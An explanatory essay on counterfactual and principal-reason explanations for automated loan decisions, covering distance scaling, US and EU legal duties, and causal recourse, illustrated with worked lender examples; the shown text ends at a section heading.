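# Counterfactual explanations, dependent features, and whether an explanation should look beyond the decision at hand

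## How counterfactual and principal-reason explanations are made

Counterfactual explanations and principal-reason explanations are two ways of telling people why an automated decision went against them. Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to decide on loans, and it turns down a woman's application. The model computes a score from facts about her, called features in machine learning, such as her income and her years in her current job. A counterfactual explanation would tell her that the decision would have been different if certain features had had other values, for instance if she had earned $5,000 more. A principal-reason explanation, the kind that United States credit law requires, would give her a short list of the factors that counted most against her. The list might include "length of employment", but not how much longer she would have needed to be in her job.

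*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) calls both kinds feature-highlighting explanations, because each names some features and leaves out the rest. Leaving features out is much of their appeal to the decision maker, the organisation that runs the model and decides. It can use as complicated a model as it likes and keep the workings secret, while the decision subject (here the applicant) gets something short enough to read. But a model may use a great many features, and someone has to choose which few go into the letter.

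### The definition

The idea of explaining a prediction by what would have changed it dates from a 2014 paper by David Martens and Foster Provost, according to *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025). The 2014 paper was about a program that labelled websites as containing adult content or not. It explained a label by giving the set of words without which the page would have got the other label. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, applied the idea to decisions about people. They were writing about the European Union's data protection regulation, and wanted a way for firms to explain individual decisions without revealing their models.

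In their example, an applicant learns that she was denied a loan because her income was £30,000, and that the lender would have offered it to her if her income had been £45,000. In general form, a model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned score p′ if those variables had had other values "and all other variables had remained constant".

The clause about the other variables describes an operation on the model's inputs, in which one field is changed, the rest of the form is left alone, and the model is run again. A computer can always do that, but an applicant may not be able to change one thing about herself and keep everything else the same. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that their method naively treats the variables as independent of one another.

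The logic of counterfactual explanations comes from the theory of knowledge, where philosophers ask whether a person would still hold a belief if some fact were different. If she would not, the fact explains the belief. The belief need not be sensible. Someone may trust a stranger more because the stranger is a Capricorn, in which case the star sign explains the trust. Likewise, a counterfactual explanation of a credit score describes how the score depends on the inputs, and it stays true even if the model is badly wrong about who repays loans.

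Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help a person understand why the decision came out as it did, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what she could change to get a different result from the current model in future. They thought one kind of statement could serve all three aims, and much of the later argument is about whether it can.

### Finding the nearest counterfactual

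Any refusal has endless counterfactuals, since an income of a million would also have done. Wachter and colleagues look for one that alters the person's values as little as possible, an idea with roots in the philosopher David Lewis's work on the "closest possible world". Their search minimises

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $x$ is the list of the applicant's actual feature values, and $x'$ is an altered list that the search tries. The model $f$ stays fixed, and $f(x')$ is its score for the altered list. The target score is $y'$. The squared term penalizes missing the target, and $d(x, x')$, the distance between the two lists, penalizes large changes to the applicant's values. The number $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how much the first penalty counts relative to the second. The search finds the best $x'$ for some $\lambda$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until $f(x')$ is close enough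 to $y'$. On a complicated model, different random starting points can lead to different answers, and Wachter and colleagues think it will often be more informative to give the person several of them.

The hard part is $d$. How large is a change of $5,000 next to a change of one year? Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD, and add up the results:

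$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $k$ runs over the features. To get the MAD of income, take the median income in the lender's data, note how far each person's income lies from it, and take the median of those gaps. For five people who earn 30, 40, 50, 60 and 200 thousand dollars, the median is 50, the gaps are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 150, and the MAD is 10. The one very high earner hardly matters, which is why the authors prefer the MAD to the more usual standard deviation. A feature that varies widely from person to person has a large MAD, so a given change in it counts as small.

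A test on law school data showed that some scaling of this sort is hard to do without. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict students' first-year marks from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. With an unscaled squared distance, the answer for one student with a grade-point average of 2.7 was to raise it to 8.4, on a scale that ordinarily ends at about 4. Grade points span a much smaller numerical range than exam scores, so even a large change in grades added relatively little to the distance. With the MAD distance, the search changed only the student's exam score, from 18.3 to 34.9.

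Barocas and colleagues reported in 2019 that the technical literature had mostly settled on scaling by MAD, and *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) still scales numerical features this way. This scaling needs a fallback for any feature whose MAD is zero, which happens when more than half the people in the data share one value. *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark for counterfactual methods, instead uses ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance and separately counts how many features change.

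### A lender with two features

To see the effect of the scale, suppose a lender approves an application if income in thousands of dollars, plus 5 times the years in the current job, is at least 60. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has been in her job for 3 years scores 40 + 15 = 55, so the lender refuses her. Either $5,000 more income or one more year in the job would have been enough.

Suppose that among this lender's past applicants the MAD of income is $10,000 and the MAD of years in the job is 4. The extra income is then at a distance of 5,000/10,000 = 0.5, and the extra year at a distance of 1/4 = 0.25. The extra year is nearer, so the lender tells her about that. The result also depends on $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the search stops at half an extra year, with a score of 57.5, because closing the rest of the gap would increase the distance more than it would reduce the penalty.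 With $\lambda$ at 1, the score reaches 59.975, which is close enough.

The same applicant then applies to a second lender, which has the same rule but different past applicants. Their incomes vary more (a MAD of $20,000) and their job histories vary less (a MAD of 2 years). The income change now has a distance of 0.25 and the extra year a distance of 0.5, so this lender tells her about income.

| | Distance of $5,000 more | Distance of one more year | What she hears about |
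|---|---|---|---|
| First lender (MADs $10,000 and 4 years) | 0.5 | 0.25 | the year |
| Second lender (MADs $20,000 and 2 years) | 0.25 | 0.5 | income |

Under the rule, one year of job history counts as much as $5,000 of income. On the first lender's scale, a year is as large a change as $2,500, so adding years is a smaller change than adding the equivalent income. On the second lender's scale, a year is as large a change as $10,000, so adding income is the smaller change. Neither lender has told her anything false, because both statements are true of both lenders. But the spread of other people's incomes and job histories determined which statement she was given, and nothing about her did. Barocas and colleagues make this objection with a similar pair of lenders, and call the scaling "somewhat arbitrary" from the point of view of someone who has to act on the result.

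The form of the distance matters as well as the scale. A mixture of $2,500 and six months would also bring her to 60, but its distance for the first lender is 0.375, which is greater than for the year alone. Adding up the scaled changes tends to put the whole adjustment on the one feature that can reach the threshold with the least distance. Wachter and colleagues chose this kind of distance partly because explanations that change few things are easier to understand. Under a Euclidean distance with the same MADs, the nearest counterfactual would be $1,000 more and about ten more months.

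### How lenders choose principal reasons

The American practice is older and looser. Creditors have had to give reasons for refusals since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, and Regulation B sets out the details. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It also says creditors need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so they can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

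For lenders that use a credit score, the interpretation describes two methods of picking the reasons and allows any other that gives substantially similar results. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest below that average.

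Some further invented figures show what this does to the applicant with 55 points.

| | Points from income | Points from years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Average of those who just passed | 48 | 12.5 | 60.5 |
| Average of all applicants | 46 | 30 | 76 |

Compared with people who just passed, she is 8 points short on income and slightly ahead on years in the job, so her notice cites income. Compared with all applicants, she is 6 points short on income and 15 short on years, so "length of employment" comes first. Barocas and colleagues point out that neither method uses the decision boundary, the line that separates approvals from refusals. People who just passed are close to that line, but the lender compares her with their averages rather than looking for the smallest change that would get her approved. The notice can therefore omit years in the job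 even when one more year would have got her the loan.

Modern credit models make it harder to work out how much each feature contributed to a refusal. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure developed at the bank Wells Fargo. It picks a reference applicant whom the model would approve and divides the gap between that applicant's score and the refused applicant's score among the features. For an additive score like the one above, each feature's share is its weight times the difference in its value between the two applicants. When features interact, a feature's effect depends on the order in which one replaces the reference applicant's values with the refused applicant's, so the procedure averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. This is a version of the Shapley value, a rule from game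 theory for dividing a joint gain among players.

Averaging can leave out the factors whose correction would lower a risk score most. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe an applicant with four factors that raise her score. A short credit history and heavy use of her credit limit together add 4, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons cites late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the full 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would not prompt her to check it.

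The reference applicant is also a choice. Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly use one with values at or near the maximum, and suggest that the median or some other percentile would be more reasonable. They also observe that the reference most favourable to the applicant is the nearest point on the decision boundary, which is a counterfactual. They worry that this reference differs from one applicant to the next and may be hard to explain to many customers. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, show in a simulation that changing the comparison group can change the leading reason, even when the applicant's record and the model stay the same. Their example is an applicant who has a recent serious late payment and is using 53 percent of her revolving credit. The late payment is the leading reason when she is compared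 with a broad sample of people who narrowly passed. Credit use becomes the leading reason when she is compared instead with people who narrowly passed with payment histories more like hers, and who use 27 percent of their credit on average.

Both kinds of explanation rely on a yardstick that the lender picks, but for different purposes. Barocas and colleagues describe a principal reason as closer to a justification, since it identifies the applicant's worst deficiencies whether or not she can do anything about them. A counterfactual is closer to guidance and tends to pick out the criteria she narrowly missed. Advice about an easy fix can leave her unaware that something she cannot change weighed far more in the decision.

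### What the explanations take for granted

For either kind to be useful to the person who receives it, Barocas and colleagues argue, four assumptions have to hold:

1. A change in the value of a feature corresponds clearly to something a person can do in the real world.
2. The distribution of the training data is enough to put different features on a common scale.
3. A decision maker can offer an explanation without regard to decisions in other areas of the person's life.
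4. The model is stable over time, has only two possible outcomes, and is monotonic, meaning that moving a feature in the recommended direction never hurts.

The clause about other variables remaining constant belongs with the first of these, because real actions often change several features at once. The example of the two lenders above counts against the second.

In this debate, "ground truth" can mean at least three things, and whether an explanation is correct depends on which one it is checked against. One is the reason in the model, meaning the inputs that produced the score. Regulation B requires this kind of correctness, since the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This is easy to check for the constructed lender, because anyone with the rule can confirm that a year adds 5 points. A statement can pass this check and still be incomplete.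 Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that doesn't change race is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the ways the decision depends on the facts.

The real-world outcome that the model predicts, here whether the applicant would repay, is a different fact. Shmueli and colleagues stress that counterfactual explanations rest on correlations in the training data, which may not match how the world works. Sudjianto and Burakov illustrate the difference with a numerical example. Suppose applicants who are otherwise alike default 10 percent of the time, and learning how one of them uses revolving credit raises that applicant's estimated chance of default to 20 percent. This increase is evidence about default, but it need not match the feature's share in the score gap, because a model can give credit use a large share even when late payments and inquiries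 already convey most of the same information.

A change also has a true cost to the person, in money, time and effort. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), a review of methods for helping people reverse unfavourable decisions, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues caution against using distance to measure this cost. The distance between two bank balances is the same in both directions, but spending $500 is easier than saving it. Similarly, a MAD of 4 years describes how job histories vary among a lender's applicants, not whether this applicant could bear to stay in their job another year.

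These gaps are the starting point for four views of what an explanation should provide to the applicant. On the decision-only view, an explanation should report only how features affect the decision. On the causal view, it must also account for how features depend on one another. For example, an applicant who changes employers for better pay starts again at zero years in the job. On the whole-life view, it must also cover how a change would affect other parts of the person's life, such as her health insurance. On the understanding-first view, an explanation should state why the decision maker decided as it did, and it should not be chosen for its usefulness as advice.

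## The view that an explanation should concern only the decision at hand

A lender that follows the decision-only view leaves the applicant to work out how she could raise her income and how that would affect her rent or health insurance. Hardly anyone defends the view under that name. Wachter and colleagues give the fullest argument for its central part, leaving causes out of the explanation, though even they qualify it. The other arguments concern how easily other people can check such an explanation and what goes wrong when a lender tries to do more.

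### A claim about the model

The applicant in the earlier example has an income of $40,000 and has been in her job for 3 years. The rule adds 5 points for each year in the job to income in thousands of dollars, so she scored 55, and a loan requires 60. "With one more year in your job, you would have got the loan" is a claim about that rule. It is true whether or not long service causes people to repay, and whether or not another year would also bring her a raise. Wachter and colleagues say that one can make such statements without knowing of any causal relationship between the facts involved.

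Wachter and colleagues compare their method to the "mini-surgeries" of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal models. In Pearl's method, an investigator sets one variable by hand, cutting it off from whatever normally determines it, and then works out how everything that depends on it changes. Wachter and colleagues also set variables by hand, but they don't work out how the person's other features would change as a result.

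In a short section on causal assumptions, they give two reasons for doing so. One is that a counterfactual can help a person find mistakes in her file. Suppose the applicant has been in her job for 4 years but someone typed 3. When she hears that one more year would have changed the result, she knows which entry to check first. Correcting it changes nothing else about her, so the clause about all other variables remaining constant is literally true.

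The distance that Wachter and colleagues use fits this purpose quite precisely. Suppose that errors in different fields arise independently, and that an error of size $e_k$ in feature $k$ has a probability density proportional to $\exp(-|e_k|/\mathrm{MAD}_k)$. This is a Laplace distribution, under which large errors are rare, though less rare than under a bell curve. The density of a whole set of errors is then proportional to

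$$\prod_k \exp\!\left(-\frac{|e_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\sum_k \frac{|e_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}\right) = \exp(-d),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the file as it stands and the corrected file. The smallest distance has the highest density, so the nearest counterfactual is the likeliest set of errors that could have turned an approval into a refusal. For the first lender in the earlier example, a missing year (at distance 0.25) comes out about 1.3 times as likely as a missing $5,000 (at distance 0.5). The fit is only rough in practice, because incomes can differ a great deal from one applicant to the next while payslips record every one of them correctly.

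The other reason, which Wachter and colleagues consider more important, is that accurate causal models are hard to build and hard to explain. They trained a small neural network to predict the risk of diabetes among women of Pima heritage, using eight features including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. Counterfactuals for this network were easy to produce. One woman would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her serum insulin level had been 154.3. A causal account would have to describe how pregnancies, age and body mass index affect one another, and someone would then have to explain it to a lay reader. Wachter and colleagues call this "extremely challenging" and add that it may be irrelevant.

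They do allow that an accurate causal model might help an expert, such as a doctor deciding which treatment would move a patient out of the at-risk group. This concession is larger than it looks, because an applicant deciding what to do next is also choosing an intervention and needs to know its effects. But their stated aim was to show how far one can get with minimal assumptions, and they claim only that counterfactuals can be useful without a causal model, not that a causal model would add nothing.

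Some true statements about a model are useful even though nobody could act on them. In the law school test described earlier, the counterfactuals for two of the five students changed their race from black to white as well as their exam scores. This is absurd as advice but valuable as evidence, because it shows that the network's treatment of those two students depended on their race. Wachter and colleagues note that this would not by itself prove illegal discrimination, but it would give a student grounds to ask questions. If explanations could mention only changes a person could make, the student would not see this evidence.

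### What Wachter and colleagues concede

Wachter and colleagues write that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to hear about, and that it also matters whether the person can change the feature and how likely the change is in the real world. They would choose among several counterfactuals based on the individual's capabilities. They also suggest calculating a change in income together with a change of career, so that the counterfactual describes "a realistic possible world".

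All of this concerns which true statements to send. Each statement is still about the model, and an auditor could confirm it by running the model again. But a lender that leaves out unchangeable features has to know which features people can change, and one that looks for realistic combinations has to know that pay and career tend to change together. That is knowledge about the world, much of it causal. So Wachter and colleagues are right that a counterfactual can be true without causal knowledge, but their advice on choosing a good one requires some.

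### Checking the statement and holding the lender to it

An outside auditor who has a lender's model and an application can detect a false statement about the model by changing one entry and seeing whether the result changes. If the lender had instead told the applicant that another year in her job would leave her better off overall, the auditor could not check this by running the model. He would need to know about her other prospects, and he might have to wait a year to find out whether the claim was true.

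A lender could go further and treat the explanation as a promise that the applicant will get the loan if she returns with 4 years in the job and everything else unchanged. Without that promise, the explanation covers only the current model, as Wachter and colleagues say, and lenders retrain their models. Suppose this lender does so within the year and its pass mark rises to 65. The applicant returns with what the letter described, scores 60, and is refused again, even though the letter was true when the lender wrote it. A promise would put the risk of retraining on the lender, which decides when to retrain.

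A counterfactual already names features and values that both sides can read off a form, so turning it into such a promise mainly requires adding an expiry date. A promise about actions ("find a better-paid job and we will lend to you") would be much harder to write, because the same action can lead to very different entries on different people's forms.

The drawback for the applicant is that the lender can use the clause about other variables to refuse her. If the lender promises her a loan at $5,000 more and she gets the money by moving to a new employer, she scores 45 + 0 = 45, and the lender can refuse her without breaking its promise. The lender also takes a risk, because, as Barocas and colleagues point out, people can often change a feature in ways the decision maker did not have in mind. A lender bound by its letter would have to lend to them as well, which would give lenders a reason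 to write vaguer letters. None of the laws discussed below makes an explanation binding in this way.

### Leaving the weighing to the applicant

Barocas and colleagues describe a man who could get credit either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job another six months. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, he might as well wait. If he needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job at once, he should hear about income. They use the example to argue that an explanation that doesn't account for time will pick out the wrong feature. A defender of the decision-only view can conclude instead that the right answer depends on things the man knows and the lender doesn't, so the lender should tell him both options and let him choose.

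The alternative is for the lender to decide what would be good for the applicant, which Barocas and colleagues call "paternalism in the name of autonomy". To do this well, the lender would have to collect much more information about his life, and he would lose some privacy. A lender allowed to choose reasons for the applicant's benefit could also choose them for its own, and he would have trouble telling which it had done. A decision-only explanation reduces this discretion but does not remove it, since the two lenders in the earlier example applied the same rule to the same woman and still told her different things.

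### What American law requires

American credit law has the scope that the decision-only view recommends. The U.S. Code's *Scope of prohibition*, the opening section of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, sets out the basic duty. A creditor has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the decision is adverse, the creditor must either send its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. The statement is adequate "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". Adverse action includes refusing credit, revoking it, changing the terms of an existing arrangement, and declining to lend substantially the amount requested.

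The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of Regulation B closely ties the reasons a lender gives for denying credit to the decision itself. Some lenders score every application and then have an officer review those that pass. If the officer turns down an applicant who passed the scoring, the notice must give the officer's reasons, even if the same factors also went into the score. The lender must give the actual reason even when the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan, and the CFPB gives the age of a car as an example.

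The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a decision relies on a credit agency's report. The lender must name the agency and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. The law thus supports the search for mistakes that Wachter and colleagues had in mind. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. These factors explain the score, but under the CFPB's interpretation, listing them does not explain the refusal. One refusal can therefore produce two lists of reasons, one for the agency's score and one for the lender's decision.

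Two CFPB circulars applied these duties to machine learning. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that using a model too complicated to understand does not excuse a creditor from giving reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with the checklist of common reasons on the bureau's sample forms. In the text published in the Federal Register (2024), the CFPB considers an algorithm that rejects an applicant because of her profession. Giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the creditor used profession as a guide to future earnings. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops would also probably have to say more than "purchasing history", such as by naming the type of shop. On this reading, a lender explaining a decision may not replace the feature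 its model used with the fact that the feature was meant to indicate.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, and both were still on its *Withdrawn Guidance* list in mid-2026. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the bureau said it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but said it would not rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

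The withdrawal removed an official interpretation of the law but did not change the law itself. The circulars were statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements. The Act and Regulation B still require specific and accurate reasons, and an appendix to the regulation still warns creditors against "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which concerns these notices.

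Enforcement has changed more than the duty has. In the same 2025 notice, the CFPB announced that it was cutting its own enforcement back to what statutes require, and noted that other federal agencies and the states have overlapping regulatory powers. This weakens the argument from checking in practice, because a false reason will stand if no auditor checks it, even if an audit could expose it in minutes.

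### What European law requires

Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union recognised such a right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. According to a summary by Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), *European Court rules that a data subject is entitled to an explanation* (2025), the customer had a right to know how the decision about her was made, in enough detail to understand and challenge it.

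According to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The court suggests that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell her to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

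This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations in the form the decision-only view favours, because the court refers to a variation in the data and not to what the person would have to do to bring it about. But "could be appropriate" does not make such an explanation a requirement. The court also did not say that a counterfactual would be enough on its own, and there is reason to doubt that it would be. Wachter and colleagues recommend counterfactuals partly because they avoid conveying the logic of the model, while the court wants the person to understand how the organisation used her data. A letter that said only "one more year would have been enough" would leave out most of that.

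Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person subject to a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems also has a right to ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

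On the wording of the Act, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general date in *Article 113*, which does not list Article 86 among its exceptions. The amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed the main obligations for credit scoring and similar systems to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary of that law, lists eleven changes, none of them to Article 86.

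However, Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act. A lender could argue that no credit model is formally high-risk until December 2027, so the right has nothing to apply to before then. An applicant could answer that the legislators postponed a long list of duties but not this one. The wording of Article 113 does not settle which reading is correct.

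None of these rules requires an explanation to cover effects on other decisions. The Fair Credit Reporting Act comes closest to recognizing such effects, because it applies to employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders, but each of them sends its own notice about its own decision. Under Article 86, the person's health and safety matter only in determining who may ask for an explanation. The GDPR entitles people to information about the "envisaged consequences" of automated decision-making, which most naturally means the decision's effects on them. It would be a stretch to read the phrase as covering what would happen to someone's housing or insurance if she changed her circumstances to get a better decision.

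The purposes behind the American rules are broader than their text. Barocas and colleagues quote the legislative history of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which predicted a "pervasive and valuable educational benefit" for people who learned where their credit status fell short. The CFPB wrote in its 2023 circular that notices help people improve their credit status and correct creditors' mistakes. Lawmakers evidently expected applicants to act on the reasons they received, but they required lenders to supply the reasons and left the planning to applicants, which is consistent with the decision-only view.

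### A true statement that does harm

The hardest case for this view is a true statement that predictably leads someone to act against her own interests. Suppose the applicant has an offer from another employer at $62,000. Moving would reset her years in the job to zero, but she would score 62 and get the loan at once. In its letter, the lender mentions only that one more year in her present job would have been enough, so she turns down the offer and gets the loan a year later. Everything in the letter was true, and the lender kept to it, but the wait was unnecessary and she earned $22,000 less. The lender could have predicted that some applicants would stay in their jobs after hearing that time in the job counts.

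One reply is to send more statements, including one that a newcomer earning $60,000 would also pass. That is still a fact about the lender's rule, but a search for the nearest counterfactual would never find it, because its distance on the first lender's scale is 20,000/10,000 + 3/4 = 2.75, against 0.25 for the extra year. Somebody who knows that people change jobs would have to add it by hand.

A better reply is to let her query the lender's system. She enters an income of $62,000 and zero years, and the system returns an approval. The lender does not have to know about the offer or predict how a new job would change her other features, because she supplies those facts herself.

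Barocas and colleagues mention this kind of exploration and warn that it will eventually reveal the model. With so simple a lender it would not take long. Suppose she guesses that the rule adds income to some multiple $a$ of her years in the job and compares the total with a pass mark $b$. If she learns that $45,000 with 3 years is just enough, and that $40,000 with 4 years is too, she has

$$45 + 3a = b, \qquad 40 + 4a = b,$$

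which gives $a = 5$ and $b = 60$, the whole rule. Other models take far more questions. The small network that Wachter and colleagues trained on the law school data had only three inputs but 941 weights. Still, the objection is about the lender's secrets, and nothing in the decision-only view requires the applicant to bear a loss so that the lender can keep them.

Questioning the model does not help when the harm lies entirely outside the lender's decision. The second lender in the earlier example gave the same applicant an explanation about income. Suppose she takes on extra shifts, earns $5,000 more and gets the loan. Unknown to her, a childcare subsidy worth $6,000 a year stops at an income of $43,000, so she now works longer hours and is $1,000 a year worse off. The lender has seen this happen to other customers, but she could not learn about the subsidy by questioning its model.

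The defenders' best answer is to separate the reason for a decision from a warning about acting on it. The lender may add that a higher income can affect benefits, and perhaps it should, but it must not leave out a reason because acting on it might hurt the applicant. If lenders did that, an applicant who saw no mention of income on her notice could not tell whether income had played no part or the lender was protecting her. She also would not think to check whether the lender had recorded her income correctly. Regulation B supports the defenders here, because it forbids a creditor to exclude any factor that was a principal reason.

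This answer works better for principal reasons than for counterfactuals. Once a lender has settled on a method, the applicant's scores determine which factors go on the notice, and a lender that drops one is hiding something. With counterfactuals, the lender always leaves out true statements because there are endlessly many. The second lender could have told her about the extra year, which was just as true and would not have made her lose the subsidy. It could easily have sent both statements when there were only two features, but with fifty somebody has to choose, and knowing that each statement is true of the model doesn't help them decide which one she should get.

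## The view that an explanation must account for how features affect one another

One way to choose among the many true statements about a model is to ask what would happen if the applicant acted on each of them. She might change employers, work more hours or wait for a raise, and any of these can change several features at once. On the causal view, if a lender ignores this, an applicant can act on a true explanation and be refused again.

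The applicant in the running example scores 55, with 40 points for income and 5 for each of her 3 years in the job, and needs 60. Suppose she reads in the letter that $5,000 more income would have been enough, and she takes a new job at $48,000. Her income is now above the figure in the letter, but her years in the job go back to zero and her score falls to 48. If she had stayed six more months and received a $2,500 raise, half the increase given in the letter, she would have got the loan.

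| What she does | Income | Years in job | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes extra shifts worth $5,000 | $45,000 | 3 | 60 | approved |
| Moves to a job at $48,000 | $48,000 | 0 | 48 | refused |
| Waits six months and gets a $2,500 raise | $42,500 | 3.5 | 60 | approved |

Only the extra shifts leave her years in the job unchanged. The advice in the letter depended on her being able to raise her income in this way. This is an example of what researchers call the assumption of independently manipulable features, which is that a person can change each feature while all the others stay the same.

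Barocas and colleagues plot the same situation with income on one axis and length of employment on the other. Taking the new job leaves the applicant on the refusal side of the decision boundary despite the higher pay, while waiting for a raise moves the applicant to the approval side with a smaller increase than the explanation specified. They also warn about features the lender leaves out of its explanation. A woman advised to earn more and reduce her debts may not know that length of employment counted at all, so she has no reason to put off a career change while she works on the other two.

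The lender could easily fix its letter by specifying $5,000 more in the present job or $20,000 more in a new one, and the applicant might have worked this out herself. Other dependencies are harder for an applicant to see. Someone told that she has too many lines of credit will probably cancel a card she doesn't use. If she has two cards with limits of $5,000 each and owes $2,000 on one, cancelling the other raises her credit use from 20 percent of her total limit to 40 percent, which many lenders count against her. Letting her query the lender's system, as a defender of the decision-only view might suggest, helps only if she knows to enter both the cancelled card and the higher credit use.

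### Searching for an action instead of a point

Karimi and colleagues separate two questions that a refused applicant might ask, namely what profile would have got her the loan and what actions would have led her to that profile. The lender can answer the first with its model alone, but to answer the second it also needs to know how the model's inputs affect one another. A good answer to the second question also answers the first, because actions that work lead to a profile that the model would approve, but a profile alone doesn't tell her how to reach it. Karimi and colleagues reviewed more than fifty technical papers and found that the vast majority dealt only with profiles.

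The usual tool for the second question is a structural causal model. As Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, define it, such a model has four parts: observed variables, unobserved background factors, an equation that produces each observed variable from other variables and background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. For the applicant with the job offer, let $J$ be 1 if she moves and 0 if she stays. Then

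$$\text{income} = 40 + 8J, \qquad \text{years} = 3(1 - J), \qquad \text{score} = \text{income} + 5 \times \text{years} = 55 - 7J.$$

Here, an intervention (Pearl's "mini-surgery") replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value. Setting $J$ to 1 gives the correct score, 48.

The result depends on which variable the analyst sets. If he sets income to 48 and leaves $J$ unchanged, her years in the job stay at 3 and the model returns 63, an approval. This is the same mistake that the independence assumption produces, despite the use of a causal model. In this example, income does not cause tenure, and a change of employer affects both. The causal model therefore helps only if it has a variable for what the person actually does, which a loan application does not record.

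Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, three of the survey's four authors, had argued earlier that recourse should mean finding the best action in a causal model, as Karimi and colleagues recount. In the version that Plečko and colleagues take as their starting point, the search is for

$$\min_{R,\,r}\ \mathrm{cost}(R = r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\hat{Y}_{R=r} = 1 \mid v) \ge t.$$

Here $R$ is the set of variables the person acts on, and $r$ is the values she gives them. $\hat{Y}_{R=r}$ is the decision after the action and all its downstream effects, with 1 for approval, and $v$ is everything the lender has recorded about her. The threshold $t$ is the lowest acceptable chance of approval. Wachter and colleagues looked for the nearest point that would be approved, whereas the goal here is to find the easiest action that would probably lead to such a point.

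The two searches can disagree even in the small example. On the first lender's scale, one more year at the same pay is nearer than six more months with a $2,500 raise, so a search for the nearest point picks the year. But if a raise is due anyway, she gets there in half the time. Suppose more generally that her pay rises steadily by $g$ thousand dollars a year. She qualifies after $T$ years, where

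$$40 + gT + 5(3 + T) = 60, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{5}{5 + g}.$$

She waits a year with no raise and six months with $g = 5$. The doctoral thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) argues that most work on causal recourse leaves out time, and proposes using the structure of the causal graph to include the time an action takes in its cost.

The search uses a probability because the file often does not settle how a person will respond. Plečko and colleagues illustrate this with a lender that looks at four yes-or-no features and requires at least three. The first could stand for a diploma and the third for a job that requires one. An applicant has none of the four and could obtain the first and the fourth. If the analyst assumes she would still lack the other two, she ends up with only two features and the action looks useless. But half of the people with the diploma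 also get the job, and her file cannot show whether she would be one of them, since she has never had the diploma. Her chance of approval is therefore one half, and the independence assumption would have hidden a route that might work.

### Income that raises spending

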